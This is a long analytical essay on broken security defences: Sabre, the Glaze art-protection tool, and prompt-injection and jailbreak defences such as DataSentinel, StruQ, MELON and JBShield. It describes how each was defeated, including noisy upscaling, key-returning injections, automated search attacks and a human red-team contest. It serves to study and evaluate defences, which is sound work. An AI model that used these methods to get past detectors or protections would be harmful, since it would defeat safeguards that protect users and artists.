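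They also defended leaving the rounding out of the paper, saying that it was not fundamental to the method and that a conference paper has limited space. Carlini replied that if the rounding was unnecessary, the defence without it was the one in the paper, and he had already reduced that defence's accuracy to 0%. If the defence needed the rounding, he said, the paper should have described it. The argument about space is weak, since the published paper runs to 19 pages and one sentence would have been enough.

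Their claim that the first release was incomplete is more plausible. Researchers often lose something when they tidy up their code for publication, and Carlini himself accepts that released code may have bugs. The private code that produced the paper's results may have included the rounding, but then those results would be for the second version, which Carlini also broke.

The two sides also disagreed about what counts as an adaptive attack and which attacks were within the paper's scope. Under any definition, the first break is within the designers' threat model. They assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the model, and such an attacker can compute the filter's gradient correctly.

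### Six emails and an appeal to the chairs

Between late March and early May, Carlini emailed Diallo and Patras six times about the change they said would stop his second attack. He wanted code, a description or a pointer to the relevant passage in the paper, and by his account he got none of them. He then asked the IEEE S&P program chairs to help him get the information. Several messages followed, but they yielded nothing new.

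Carlini published his post and his attack paper two weeks before the conference. Diallo gave his talk on the second day of the conference. By then the first two breaks were public, but Carlini had not yet received the third version of the code.

This account of the correspondence comes only from Carlini, and six weeks is not long to repair research code. More fundamentally, nobody outside the project could tell which code had produced the published results. If the conference had kept a copy of the code from the time of submission, as USENIX now does for most papers, the chairs could have compared it with the later versions and established whether the rounding was part of the defence their reviewers had accepted.

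### Carlini's criticism of the reviewers

Carlini criticised the reviewers more than the designers' bugs. He wrote that they were either unable to do the work correctly or too overworked to do it. He compared the paper to a claimed proof that P = NP, the best-known open question in theoretical computer science. Even a reviewer who knew nothing about the subject would be suspicious of that claim and ask for an expert. After a decade of failed attempts to solve adversarial examples, he thought a claim to have done so should get the same reaction.

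He acknowledged that the criticism was harsh and that reviewers are volunteers. Several people he respected had tried to talk him out of publishing it. He did not expect reviewers to accept only unbreakable defences, since most defences in security eventually fail. But breaking one usually takes a new idea, and breaking Sabre took only a correction to its own test.

Reviewers' workload is a reasonable excuse for missing the bugs in the code, but a poor one for missing the speech results, which a reviewer could have questioned by comparing two numbers in one row of a table. The MNIST result is somewhere in between, because someone who knows the solid-grey bound can check it in a minute, but a reviewer from another part of security may never have heard of that bound, even though it is in the 2019 checklist.

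### The published record

dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists Diallo and Patras's paper in the 2024 proceedings. The entry shows no correction or retraction and does not mention that the defence has been broken.

Other pages are more misleading. On one undated website about conference talks, a machine-written review of Diallo and Patras's presentation calls Sabre "a genuinely impactful and well-engineered defense" and does not mention the breaks.

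## Glaze: what a distinguished paper award and a prize recognised

Unlike Sabre's designers, the designers of Glaze included several adaptive attacks in their paper. More than a thousand artists helped them evaluate the tool, which they released for free. USENIX gave the paper two awards in 2023. In June 2024, four researchers showed that forgers could get past much of the protection with tools that already existed when Glaze came out.

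Glaze is meant to stop style mimicry. A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion draws a picture from a written description. A forger can download about 20 of an artist's pictures and fine-tune the model on them (train it a little further) until it draws new pictures in that artist's style. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) reports that this takes an average of 18.3 minutes on a cheap graphics card.

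### How Glaze disguises a style

An artist runs Glaze on each picture before posting it. The tool adds small changes, which Shan and colleagues call a cloak, in three steps:

1. Glaze picks a target style that differs clearly from the artist's own, such as Van Gogh's for a realist.
2. An image model redraws the picture in the target style, with the same subject and layout.
3. Glaze searches for a small change to the original that makes the model's internal description of it resemble that of the redrawn version.

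That internal description is a list of numbers, which a part of the model called the feature extractor computes from the picture. If x is the original, δ the change, R the redrawn version and Φ the extractor, Glaze looks for the δ that minimises

distance between Φ(x + δ) and Φ(R), with the visible size of δ below p

The perturbation budget p is 0.05. Glaze measures visible size with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look to people.

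Redrawing the artist's own picture in the target style keeps Glaze from using its budget to change the subject. Suppose the extractor used only two numbers, one for subject and one for style, and the budget let Glaze move the description by 3 units. The artist's portrait is at (5, 2), and the redrawn portrait is at (5, 9). Moving towards the redrawn portrait takes the description to (5, 5), which changes only the style. If Glaze aimed at some other painting in the target style, at (12, 9), the description would end up at about (7.1, 4.1), and the subject would change as much as the style. Fawkes, an earlier tool for hiding faces from recognition systems, aims at a different picture in this way. When Shan and colleagues adapted it to art, artists rated its protection successful only 41% of the time.

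A cloak is an adversarial example made by the defender, in this case the artist, rather than by the attacker. The budget therefore limits the artist, who must not spoil the picture. The forger has no budget, may blur, enlarge or redraw the picture before training, and may choose any model and training method. A program also cannot reliably decide whether the forger has succeeded, because nobody has a mathematical definition of an artist's style.

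### Artists as judges

Shan and colleagues therefore asked artists to judge the results. The first survey had 1,156 artists, and 151 of them took a second survey that covered the countermeasures. Each judge saw four originals by one artist and four imitations, then rated Glaze's protection on a five-point scale. The success rate is the share of judges who chose "successful" or "very successful". The imitations copied 13 artists, including four current professionals who supplied private work that was not in public training data.

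| What the forger trained on or did | Judges who rated the protection successful |
|---|---|
| Unprotected pictures | 4.6% |
| Protected pictures | 93.3% |
| Used a different feature extractor from the artist's | over 90.2% |
| Had three unprotected pictures for every protected one | 87.2% |
| Added noise to the protected pictures or compressed them | over 87.4% |
| Did the same, then cleaned up the finished imitations | over 85.3% |
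| Trained the extractor to ignore cloaks | over 88.7% |

The judges knew they were rating Glaze, and many feared for their jobs, so they had reason to hope it worked. But they rated only 4.6% of unprotected cases as successfully protected, so they weren't approving everything they saw.

The countermeasures in the last three rows are less convincing. A model trained on noisy pictures learns to draw noisy pictures, and the judges counted an ugly imitation as a success for Glaze. That makes sense for the artist, because an ugly imitation is little use to a forger, but it also means that a clumsy countermeasure makes Glaze look strong. One way to find the cause of the ugliness is to run the same steps on unprotected pictures. If those imitations are just as ugly, the noise is the cause and the cloak may have done nothing.

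In these tests, the forger tried to repair the damage too late. Shan and colleagues ran the denoising and upscaling tools on the finished imitations, after the model had learned from damaged pictures.

### What the awards were for

Glaze, by Shan and colleagues, won a Distinguished Paper Award and a share of the 2023 Internet Defense Prize, according to its USENIX page. Meta funds the prize, which dates from 2014. An awards committee of program committee members recommended three papers, and Glaze tied for first place with TreeSync, a paper on managing groups in secure messaging (USENIX, 2023). USENIX gave no reasons for the choice in its announcement.

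The 2026 call for papers requires winners of the prize to have a working prototype that contributes significantly to the security of the internet. But USENIX says the prize recognises "the direction of the research and not necessarily its progress to date". Under that rule, a committee could give the prize to a promising defence that it expected someone to break.

It is less clear that the rule applied to Glaze. USENIX's 2023 policies introduce the prize as the later calls do, as a reward for research that "meaningfully makes the internet more secure", but the sentence about direction is confirmed only for 2026. The 2027 call omits that sentence and keeps the rest of the description, including the aim of steering researchers towards high-impact areas. The omission is not in the call's list of main changes and may simply have been made to shorten the text. Without the sentence, the prize is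 easier to read as a verdict on how well a system works.

The rules for distinguished papers are even vaguer, since the 2027 call sets no criteria for them. It also has no procedure for reviewing an award or prize after someone breaks the winning work. A committee could reasonably have admired Glaze for taking on a new and urgent problem, for its unusually large study of the people affected, or for a tool that artists had downloaded more than 740,000 times by June 2023. All of these reasons would hold even if a determined forger could defeat the cloak. Awards can also go to refutations, such as Carlini and Wagner's in 2017.

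Timing also limits what an award can recognise. According to the chairs' message from USENIX (2023), the last submission deadline was 7 February 2023. Shan and colleagues released Glaze in March and presented the paper in August, so outsiders had about five months to attack it before the conference. Several tried, and the final paper describes the two most serious attempts. One used a newer mimicry method and the other smoothed the pixels. The paper reports that Glaze withstood both.

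Others took the awards as evidence that the tool worked. Redenbaugh (2023), writing for the University of Chicago, where the team is based, reported that Glaze had won both awards "for its ability to protect artist's work from being replicated". An artist reading this would have had no reason to think the prize might have been given for the direction of the research.

### Getting past the cloak

The June 2024 attack came from Hönig, Rando and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind. They tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), which later appeared at ICLR 2025.

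Glaze protected art less well than its designers had reported, even before Hönig and colleagues tried to get around it. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, the version named in the Glaze paper, with a standard public script. The Glaze team then shared its own script, which produced poorer imitations even from unprotected art. Hönig and colleagues suggest this may be because the script used version 1.5 of the model. Artists can't control which script a forger uses, so a protection that depends on the script is of little use to them.

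Hönig and colleagues then tried four ways of weakening the cloak:

- adding random noise to the protected pictures
- having an image generator lightly redraw them, a method called DiffPure
- adding noise and then running an upscaler, a tool that enlarges a picture and fills in detail
- IMPRESS++, a more complicated method that needs access to the model's internals

The third, noisy upscaling, worked best. It slightly changes a countermeasure that Shan and colleagues had tested with a similar upscaler. They had compressed the pictures instead of adding noise, and the upscaler exaggerated the compression marks. The upscaler's developers had trained it on pictures with added noise, so it was much better at removing noise. Hönig and colleagues also cleaned the pictures before training the model on them, so it never learned from the damage.

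They compared two imitations at a time, one from a model trained on protected art and one from a model trained on unprotected art. Crowd workers said which looked better and, separately, which was closer to the artist's style. The imitation from the model trained on protected art should win 50% of the votes if the protection had no effect, and almost none if it worked perfectly. The study covered ten artists, with ten descriptions for each artist and five votes on each pair, so every figure below is based on 500 votes.

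| What the forger did to Glaze-protected art | Votes won on quality | Votes won on style |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.2% | 30.8% |
| Added noise | 29.6% | 35.4% |
| DiffPure | 32.0% | 37.6% |
| IMPRESS++ | 35.4% | 27.8% |
| Noisy upscaling | 39.4% | 41.6% |
| Best of the four for each picture | 56.6% | 51.2% |

Hönig and colleagues used the Glaze paper's results to predict scores on this scale. In that paper, imitations succeeded 6% of the time on protected art and failed 4% of the time on unprotected art. An imitation of protected art should beat an imitation of unprotected art only if the first succeeds or the second fails, so it should win at most 10% of the votes. Even a forger who did nothing special to get around the protection won more than 20%. The comparison is rough because only one of the studies used artists as judges.

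In the last row of the table, the forger gets four attempts for each picture and the rival only one, so a figure above 50% doesn't mean that protected art makes better imitations. Real forgers can also make four attempts and keep the best, though. Noisy upscaling, at about 40%, is the fairer measure of a single method. It removed most of Glaze's effect, but the cloak still made a small difference.

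Results also varied widely around the average, and artists had no way to check how vulnerable they were. Against noisy upscaling, one contemporary artist's protected art won only 12% of the votes on quality, while another's won 54%. The model tended to imitate the least vulnerable artists badly even from unprotected art, so Glaze may have done little to protect them.

The study was also limited by who judged the imitations. Hönig and colleagues wanted artists to do it, but most of those they approached were reluctant to help expose weaknesses in tools that protect them. A few agreed that the imitations of their own work succeeded. Crowd workers may miss things that an artist would notice, but they are closer to the customers a forger might win over.

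Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested the code of an earlier attack, IMPRESS, and reported several limitations in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*. According to Hönig and colleagues' summary, they objected that IMPRESS relied on automatic scores instead of human judges and worked poorly on artists who were not already famous. The new study answered both objections. Averaged over the three tools, noisy upscaling did about equally well on historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%).

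### Pictures that nobody can update

A new version of Glaze can protect new pictures, but not copies that a forger already has. Hönig and colleagues argue that this puts artists at a permanent disadvantage. The artist has to choose a cloak before posting, so the forger can choose a method afterwards and, if it fails, keep the files and try again when someone publishes a better attack.

The Glaze team answers that artists will update the tool and glaze their pictures again. That helps against forgers who have not yet downloaded anything, but internet archives may keep the older files, and a forger needs only about 20 pictures. Many artists also have work online from before Glaze came out in March 2023, which a forger can use instead.

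Shan and colleagues had tested for this problem with three unprotected pictures for every protected one, and 87.2% of judges still rated the protection successful. But the forger in that test trained on the whole mixture. A forger who sorted the pictures by date and discarded the newer ones would be training on unprotected art, for which the protection rate was 4.6%. Shan and colleagues concede that forgers can mimic established artists from their older work alone.

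Forgers may also be able to identify protected pictures by inspecting them. Shan and colleagues tried this with an outlier detector, which looks for pictures that differ from an artist's known originals, but it found fewer than 53% of the protected ones. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) took a more direct approach in *LightShed*, a paper at the same conference that had honoured Glaze two years earlier. Anyone can run the public tools on any picture, so an attacker can produce as many protected examples as they like and train a network to recognise what the tools add. The network then estimates the cloak on a new picture and removes it.

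LightShed detected 99.98% of pictures protected by NightShade, a related tool, and raised no false alarms on unprotected ones. Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed also works against Glaze, but the detection figures in their abstract are for NightShade only. According to the LightShed project page, Glaze and NightShade have together been downloaded over 8.8 million times. The researchers share their code only on request and for research.

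*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that general-purpose image-editing models can also defeat such protections, even though they weren't designed to, and warns that the threat may grow as those models improve.

### The Glaze team's replies

The Glaze Project thanked Hönig and colleagues in its reply for testing the tool rigorously and for disclosing the attack before publication. The team confirmed in its own tests that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on the first version of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0. But it objected that the attack often spoiled the picture, especially faces, detailed textures and areas of high contrast.

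The Glaze team had based this objection on its own version of the attack. When Hönig and colleagues later shared their code, the team added a note acknowledging that the shared code produced better pictures than its own version. As in the earlier cases, the designers had tested their defence with a weaker attack than the one they faced, but this time they published the correction themselves.

The team also released version 2.1, with what it called short-term changes to resist noisy upscaling. Hönig and colleagues had tried version 2.0 on one artist's work and still got almost perfect imitations, but they did not repeat the user study. They accept that 2.1 protects against the specific attacks in their paper, but expect new ones. According to the Glaze Project's *Glaze and Nightshade*, version 2.2 added support for newer graphics cards.

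Shan and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that a future countermeasure might defeat Glaze and expose art that it had previously protected, and they told users the same on the download page, by email and on Twitter. This warning fits LightShed well. It fits noisy upscaling less well, because that 2024 attack used methods that existed before Glaze did, and Shan and colleagues had missed it in their original tests.

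The Glaze Project also gives artists a mixed message on its website. It warns that the tool is "not a permanent solution against AI mimicry", and lists IMPRESS and noisy upscaling as the two known attacks, without mentioning LightShed. But on the same page it tells artists that compressing a picture, smoothing it or adding noise will not break Glaze. Each of those steps alone may leave the cloak working, but adding noise is also the first half of noisy upscaling.

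### The dispute over disclosure and code

Carlini, one of the researchers behind the attack, defended its publication in his blog post *Why I attack* on 24 June 2024. He wrote that Ben Zhao, a leader of the Glaze team, had criticised him on a public chat server with 15,000 members and doubted that Carlini cared about improving security (Carlini, 2024).

Carlini argues that whether researchers should delay publishing a flaw depends on whether anyone can repair the damage. A website's owner can fix a flaw for everyone at once, so a researcher should report it privately and wait. Carlini says he kept quiet for four years about a flaw in his university's enrolment system. But if someone breaks an encryption method, people who have stored old messages can read them, and waiting only lets more people rely on the broken method. He puts Glaze in the same group as broken encryption, because every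 day of delay would lead more artists to post pictures under a protection that did not work. He says the attackers sent Zhao's group a draft to check for errors but saw no reason to wait for a patch.

This argument leaves out the harm publication can do to artists whose pictures are already online. Forgers can use the published method on those pictures, and the artists can do nothing about it. How much that matters depends on how many forgers would have found the method anyway. The attack combined standard tools, and Shan and colleagues had already published a closely related method, so keeping it secret probably wouldn't have protected artists for long.

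The two sides also had trouble testing each other's work. The Glaze team could not share the tool's source code, so Hönig and colleagues had to run the Windows application without knowing its internal settings. The Glaze Project says it keeps the code closed "so as to raise the bar for adaptive attacks". This makes some attacks harder, but neither noisy upscaling nor LightShed needs the code, because the first works on the protected picture alone and the second learns from pictures that the application produces. The closed code did more to hinder independent testing than to stop these two attacks. Relying on secret code also goes against Kerckhoffs' principle.

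### Raised cost and robustness

The Glaze team disagrees with Hönig and colleagues mainly about whether imperfect protection is worth having. The Glaze Project compares Glaze to virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them. Experts in ABC News' *Artists are taking things into their own hands to protect their work* similarly say that such tools make mimicry harder without ending it.

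This is a different claim from the one in the award-winning paper. The paper's abstract says that Glaze disrupts mimicry more than 85% of the time against adaptive countermeasures, which is a claim about robustness, and noisy upscaling refutes it. Glaze could still make forgers need more time, money and skill. To test that, researchers would have to measure the increase and how many forgers give up as a result. Shan and colleagues measured whether imitations succeeded, but did not try to measure what forgers needed to make them.

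Hönig and colleagues' results offer some support for the weaker claim. A forger who took no steps against Glaze won 22% to 31% of the votes, well below the 50% expected without protection. Glaze therefore hinders forgers who don't know about it or don't bother to remove it.

The comparison with spam filters is weak, however. When a spam filter lets a message through, the user deletes it, and the operator can update the filter before the next one arrives. A forger who gets past Glaze has a model of the artist's style and can keep using it. Shan and colleagues describe an online marketplace where people already share models fine-tuned on particular artists. If one person there gets past the cloak and uploads the model, everyone else can copy the style without having to defeat the cloak themselves.

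Whether an imperfect tool is better than none also depends on what the artist would do without it. In Shan and colleagues' survey, 53% of the artists who posted work online expected to reduce or remove it because of AI mimicry. If those artists keep posting because they trust Glaze, and a forger then strips the cloak, the artists are worse off than if they had taken their pictures down. The harm that Hönig and colleagues fear is most likely in this group. Artists who would have posted anyway lose only a few minutes per picture and a little image quality, and they gain some protection from careless forgers.

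## DataSentinel and the re-testing of language-model defences

The designers of Glaze tested several countermeasures but missed one that used ordinary tools. Much the same happened in 2025 to DataSentinel, a defence against prompt injection. Such attacks work because a language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as a single text, so it may follow instructions hidden in that material.

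Suppose a company's assistant summarises incoming email, and an attacker sends an email telling the assistant to forward bank statements to an outside address. The company could put a detector in front of the assistant to block such emails. But the detector must let ordinary emails through, and many of those also contain requests.

### A detector that should fall for the attack

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, built their detector from a language model that is easy to fool. IEEE S&P published the paper in 2025. The detector checks each email in three steps:

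1. The defender picks a random string of letters, the secret key.
2. The detector receives an instruction to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows. The email comes next, in the same prompt.
3. If the detector's answer contains the key, the email passes as clean. If the key is missing, the defender assumes that the detector followed an instruction in the email instead, and blocks the email.

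This idea, called known-answer detection, dates from 2022. It works only if the detector reliably returns the key for clean text and reliably loses it when the text contains an instruction. Ordinary language models do neither consistently, so Liu and colleagues trained one to do both. *DataSentinel* describes the training as a minimax problem, which in simplified form is to choose the detector's weights so as to minimise

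(errors on clean text) + (the most errors an attacker can cause on contaminated text)

Training alternates between two steps. One uses gradients to search for injected text that the current detector would miss, and the other adjusts the detector to catch it. Madry and colleagues' adversarial training for image classifiers, which survived the 2018 tests, has the same form. In both cases the model learns only from attacks that the search finds. An image search can follow the gradient directly and may change the image only slightly, whereas a text search has to choose among separate words, and the attacker may write almost anything.

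Liu and colleagues also attacked their own defence. Their tests pair a task the user wants, such as correcting grammar, with a different task the attacker wants, such as detecting spam. Their adaptive attacks included hand-written text and a gradient-based search. According to a summary by Nasr and colleagues, the detector caught almost all of the contaminated inputs from both kinds of attack. *DataSentinel* concludes that the method is effective against both existing and adaptive attacks.

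### How the inspected text can affect the key

*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) reports a more general weakness. Known-answer detection assumes that the key can appear in the answer only if the detector followed the defender's instruction. But the detector reads the key and the email in the same prompt, so text in the email can influence whether it returns the key, even if the attacker doesn't know the key.

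Choudhary and colleagues write the detector's miss rate as the sum of two probabilities:

miss rate = P(detector follows the defender's instruction) + P(detector follows the injected text) × k

Here k is 1 if following the injected text also returns the key, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a well-trained detector follows the injected text 95% of the time and the defender's instruction the other 5%. It misses 5% of ordinary injections, for which k is 0, but every injection from an attacker who can make k equal 1. Training makes the detector more likely to follow injected text, which reduces misses caused by following the defender's instruction but increases misses caused by following injected text that returns the key.

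Choudhary and colleagues tested the detector that Liu and colleagues had released. They first gave it 500 prompts with different random keys, and used a marker word in the answer to show which instruction it had followed. The detector returned the key because of the injected text 94.8% of the time. They then ran complete attacks on seven tasks, with 600 contaminated inputs for each. For comparison, they repeated the tests on Mistral-7B, the model Liu and colleagues had trained the detector from.

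| Attacker's task | Attacks caught by DataSentinel | Attacks caught by the untrained model | Clean inputs the untrained model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hate speech | 1.3% | 90.0% | 82% |
| Correcting grammar | 2.5% | 95.5% | 81% |
| Detecting spam | 5.0% | 95.2% | 79% |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative (sentiment analysis) | 6.3% | 89.5% | 85% |
| Spotting duplicate sentences | 11.8% | 88.3% | 100% |
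| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 12.7% | 91.5% | 97% |
| Summarising | 53.5% | 93.0% | 92% |

DataSentinel did best on summarising, the attacker's task in its training. On other tasks it caught fewer than one attack in seven, so its training carried over poorly.

Choudhary and colleagues conclude that the training did not improve robustness, because the untrained model caught far more of their attacks. That comparison is much less damaging given the last column, which shows that the untrained model flagged nearly everything, clean or not, and so would catch most attacks even if it couldn't distinguish them from clean inputs. DataSentinel flagged at most 1% of clean inputs and caught all the attacks in a set of older, non-adaptive ones. The training produced a usable detector for those attacks, but not for attacks by someone who knew how it worked.

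To succeed, an attack must get past the detector and then make the assistant obey the injected instruction. When Choudhary and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet as the assistant and sentiment analysis as the attacker's task, the attack scored 88.8%. The same model scored 96% when they asked it directly to do the task. Results were lower for other tasks and models, and lowest for summarising, at 9% to 14%.

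The attack stays within Liu and colleagues' threat model, in which the attacker knows the wording of the detector's instruction but not the key. It needs no access to the detector's weights and no automated search. Choudhary and colleagues point out that it resembles some of the hand-written attacks that had already been tried. Liu and colleagues reported that their attacks almost never got past the detector, but the new attack did so 47% to 99% of the time. A reviewer who checked the DataSentinel paper for an adaptive attack would have found one of roughly the right kind, with a reassuring result.

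Choudhary and colleagues doubt that more training would repair the defence, because an attacker can keep rewording the same idea. They also doubt that hiding the detector's instruction would help much. They advise replacing a detector that follows instructions in the text it checks with one that only classifies the text as contaminated or not. Other defences that already worked this way also soon failed.

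### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that they had got past twelve defences for language models, including DataSentinel and four simpler detectors. The study is in the programme of USENIX Security 2026, which lists the researchers' affiliations as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions. Some of them had done the same with thirteen image defences in 2020.

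They chose the twelve defences to cover a wide range of techniques, so the results are not an estimate of the share of all published defences that would fail. Some protect against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get answers that the model's developers trained it to refuse. DataSentinel and StruQ had appeared at the main security conferences. Circuit Breakers, MELON and PIGuard came from the machine-learning and language-processing conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ACL, and Model Armor is a commercial product from Google.

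*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2025) reported at USENIX Security that its defence greatly improved resistance to prompt injection with little or no loss of usefulness. One of its four designers, Chawin Sitawarin, was also a main contributor to the study that broke it. Another designer, David Wagner, had broken defensive distillation with Carlini nine years earlier, but this experience did not keep StruQ from being broken too.

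All the attacks repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes some text, scores how well it worked, keeps the most promising attempts and revises them. Nasr and colleagues used four versions:

- gradient-based search, which they found unreliable and tried on only one defence
- reinforcement learning, in which a language model writes attacks and training rewards it for the ones that score well
- evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites the best attempts so far, for up to 800 tries
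- people, who entered a contest with prizes

For each defence they picked the versions they thought most likely to work. The table gives the highest success rate an automated attack reached against each defence on its own. The figures come from different models and tasks, so they are not a ranking of the defences.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 99% |
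| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 100% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised warning to the prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on known jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on known injections | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known injections | 96% |
| Protect AI | Separate detector | 94% |
| PromptGuard | Separate detector | 99% |
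| Model Armor | Separate detector | 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice, once with a hidden dummy request, and compares | 95% |
| DataSentinel | Secret key | Every case tested |

Reinforcement learning found a different attack on DataSentinel from Choudhary and colleagues'. The injected text reinterpreted the user's task instead of openly replacing it, and the model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. For much of the run, the attack scored badly because the detector stopped everything. It then found a few texts that partly worked, and improved very quickly. A designer who had run the same attack on a smaller budget would have seen only the low scores and might have concluded that the defence was robust.

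The high figures also depend on which model the defence protects. Against Spotlighting, the evolutionary search succeeded 99% of the time when the assistant was Gemini 2.5 Pro and 47% of the time when it was GPT-5 Mini. With no defence, the search succeeded against GPT-5 Mini 75% of the time. Nasr and colleagues expect that more attempts would raise the lower figures, but they did not test this.

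Results for GPT-5 Mini also show how little a fixed attack can establish. The ready-made attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office work, succeeded 0% of the time against GPT-5 Mini with no defence. A defence that did nothing would therefore have got a perfect score.

PIGuard held up best among the detectors. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it cut the search attack's success rate from 100% to 71%, but it also cut the share of legitimate tasks the assistant completed from 74% to 39%.

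Nasr and colleagues left out one group of defences that would have done better. These make the assistant plan all its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so an injected instruction can't add a new one. The researchers did not run their attack on these defences because it was certain to fail in most of the selected scenarios. They note that such defences suit only some tasks, since an assistant often has to read something before it can decide what to do. The finding that all twelve tested defences failed would have been less striking if the sample had included a few of these.

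### The human contest

More than 500 people entered the contest, which had $20,000 in prizes. In each of its 40 challenges, contestants had to make a simulated assistant take a particular harmful action. They typed text that the assistant would come across while working, watched what it did, and tried again. Shorter attacks earned more points. The contestants did not know which challenges had a defence.

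The contestants beat every challenge. On 29 scenarios that the evolutionary search also attempted, the contestants together beat all of them and the search beat 69%. This comparison favours the contestants, because a scenario counted as beaten if any one of up to several hundred people succeeded, while the search had a single run. Only three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them beat 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

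The success rate per submission ranged from 0.0% (rounded) to 43.7%, which gives a very different impression. The table shows four of the pairings that Nasr and colleagues tested.

| Defence and model | Successful submissions without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| MELON, Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning | 11.1% | 0.4% |
| MELON, GPT-5 at low effort | 1.9% | 2.4% |
| Spotlighting, Grok 4 | 10.9% | 2.7% |
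| Spotlighting, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.8% | 43.7% |

Contestants chose which challenges to try and how often, and someone who had found a working text would submit many variations to shorten it. The last row therefore does not necessarily mean that Spotlighting made the model easier to attack, and the first row is only weak evidence that MELON helped.

If the first row is roughly right, though, MELON cut an attacker's chances from one in nine to one in 250. That would help a company that receives a handful of malicious emails, but it would help less against someone who sends a million, since about 4,000 would still succeed. An attacker who finds one text that works can also send it to everyone.

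### Why language models are harder to test than image classifiers

With image classifiers, a short program such as PGD finds adversarial examples far better than any person could. Similar methods work much less well on language models. Text consists of separate words, so an attacker can't adjust it in tiny steps along a gradient, and changing one word may have a large and unpredictable effect. Nasr and colleagues give the example of GCG, the best-known gradient attack on language models, which takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to optimise a string of about 20 tokens, or short pieces of text.

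It is also harder to tell whether an attack on a language model has worked. A program can check an attack on an image classifier by comparing two labels, but someone must judge whether the answer to a jailbreak is harmful. Researchers usually leave that judgement to another language model, which an attack can also fool. An automated attacker may therefore exploit the scoring instead of the defence. In the StruQ tests, one version of the attacker raised its score by repeating the same string many times, which exploited a general tendency of language models rather than a weakness in StruQ. Because of this risk, Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand.

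Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing these defences has more in common with ordinary computer security, in which experts craft an attack for each system, than with research on adversarial examples. Reviewers therefore have no easy minimum test to request. They can ask the designers of an image defence to run AutoAttack, but no package for language models is as trusted, and a program committee can't hold a contest for every submission. The researchers recommend that designers spend time trying to break their own defence by hand, and release it in a form that others can easily test.

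### Objections about budgets and realism

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with large amounts of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence works at all, rather than how much computing it takes to break. In their view, a defence that fails after a cluster of graphics processors has run for a day should not count as secure. One objection is that most real attackers have no cluster, so a company may only need a defence that makes attacks expensive.

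This objection applies more to their assumption than to their results. When the evolutionary search succeeded, it usually needed few queries. The median was 14 against Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting, and the medians ranged from 13 to 110 across all pairings of models and defences, excluding scenarios in which the search never succeeded. An attacker could send that many queries in an afternoon without special hardware.

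A stronger objection is that the attackers in these tests could see more than a real attacker might. Nasr and colleagues gave the search each detector's verdict and confidence score, and contestants could watch the assistant's reasoning and actions live. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant sees none of this. They could practise on their own copy if the company uses a product that anyone can buy, but not if it has built its own. Even so, with a Llama model as the assistant, the search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without any information about how MELON worked, and 95% of the time with full information.

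Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can be useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. The Glaze team fell back on the same modest claim, and testing it here would likewise require measuring the resources that attacks require.

### JBShield: broken and rebuilt

A 2026 study of another defence did measure cost. JBShield, from USENIX Security 2025, looks for jailbreaks in the numbers a language model computes internally while reading a prompt. Its designers compared these numbers for harmful and harmless prompts and took the main difference as a "toxic" direction. They found a "jailbreak" direction by comparing jailbreak prompts with plain harmful ones. JBShield scores each new prompt on both directions and flags it only if both scores exceed their thresholds.

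Suppose both thresholds are 0.5. A prompt with a toxic score of 0.8 and a jailbreak score of 0.7 triggers the alarm. If an attacker lowers the toxic score to 0.4, the prompt passes, whatever its jailbreak score.

JBShield's designers had tested an adaptive attack, a version of GCG that tried to lower the toxic score and raise the jailbreak score. It succeeded 0% of the time on Llama-3-8B. Raising the jailbreak score does not help a prompt get past the detector, so that part of the attack was wasted. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) also started from GCG. Their simpler variations did not work consistently, but an attack that both lowered the toxic score and suppressed the internal signal that leads the model to refuse succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five settings, and 53.4% at best.

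JBShield's second part changes the model's internal numbers to weaken a jailbreak. Against the full system, the attack succeeded up to 30.7% of the time. Recalibrating JBShield with 10 to 50 examples of each kind of prompt did not stop the attack. Derya and Sunar tested one model and one family of attacks, but their result is enough to refute a claim of 0% attack success in the same setting.

They then designed a replacement. JBShield takes each score from a single layer of the model, one of the dozens of stages through which it processes text. The new defence measures the refusal signal at several layers and several positions in the prompt, which gives 15 numbers, and checks whether the combination is unusual. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how the numbers normally vary together:

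distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

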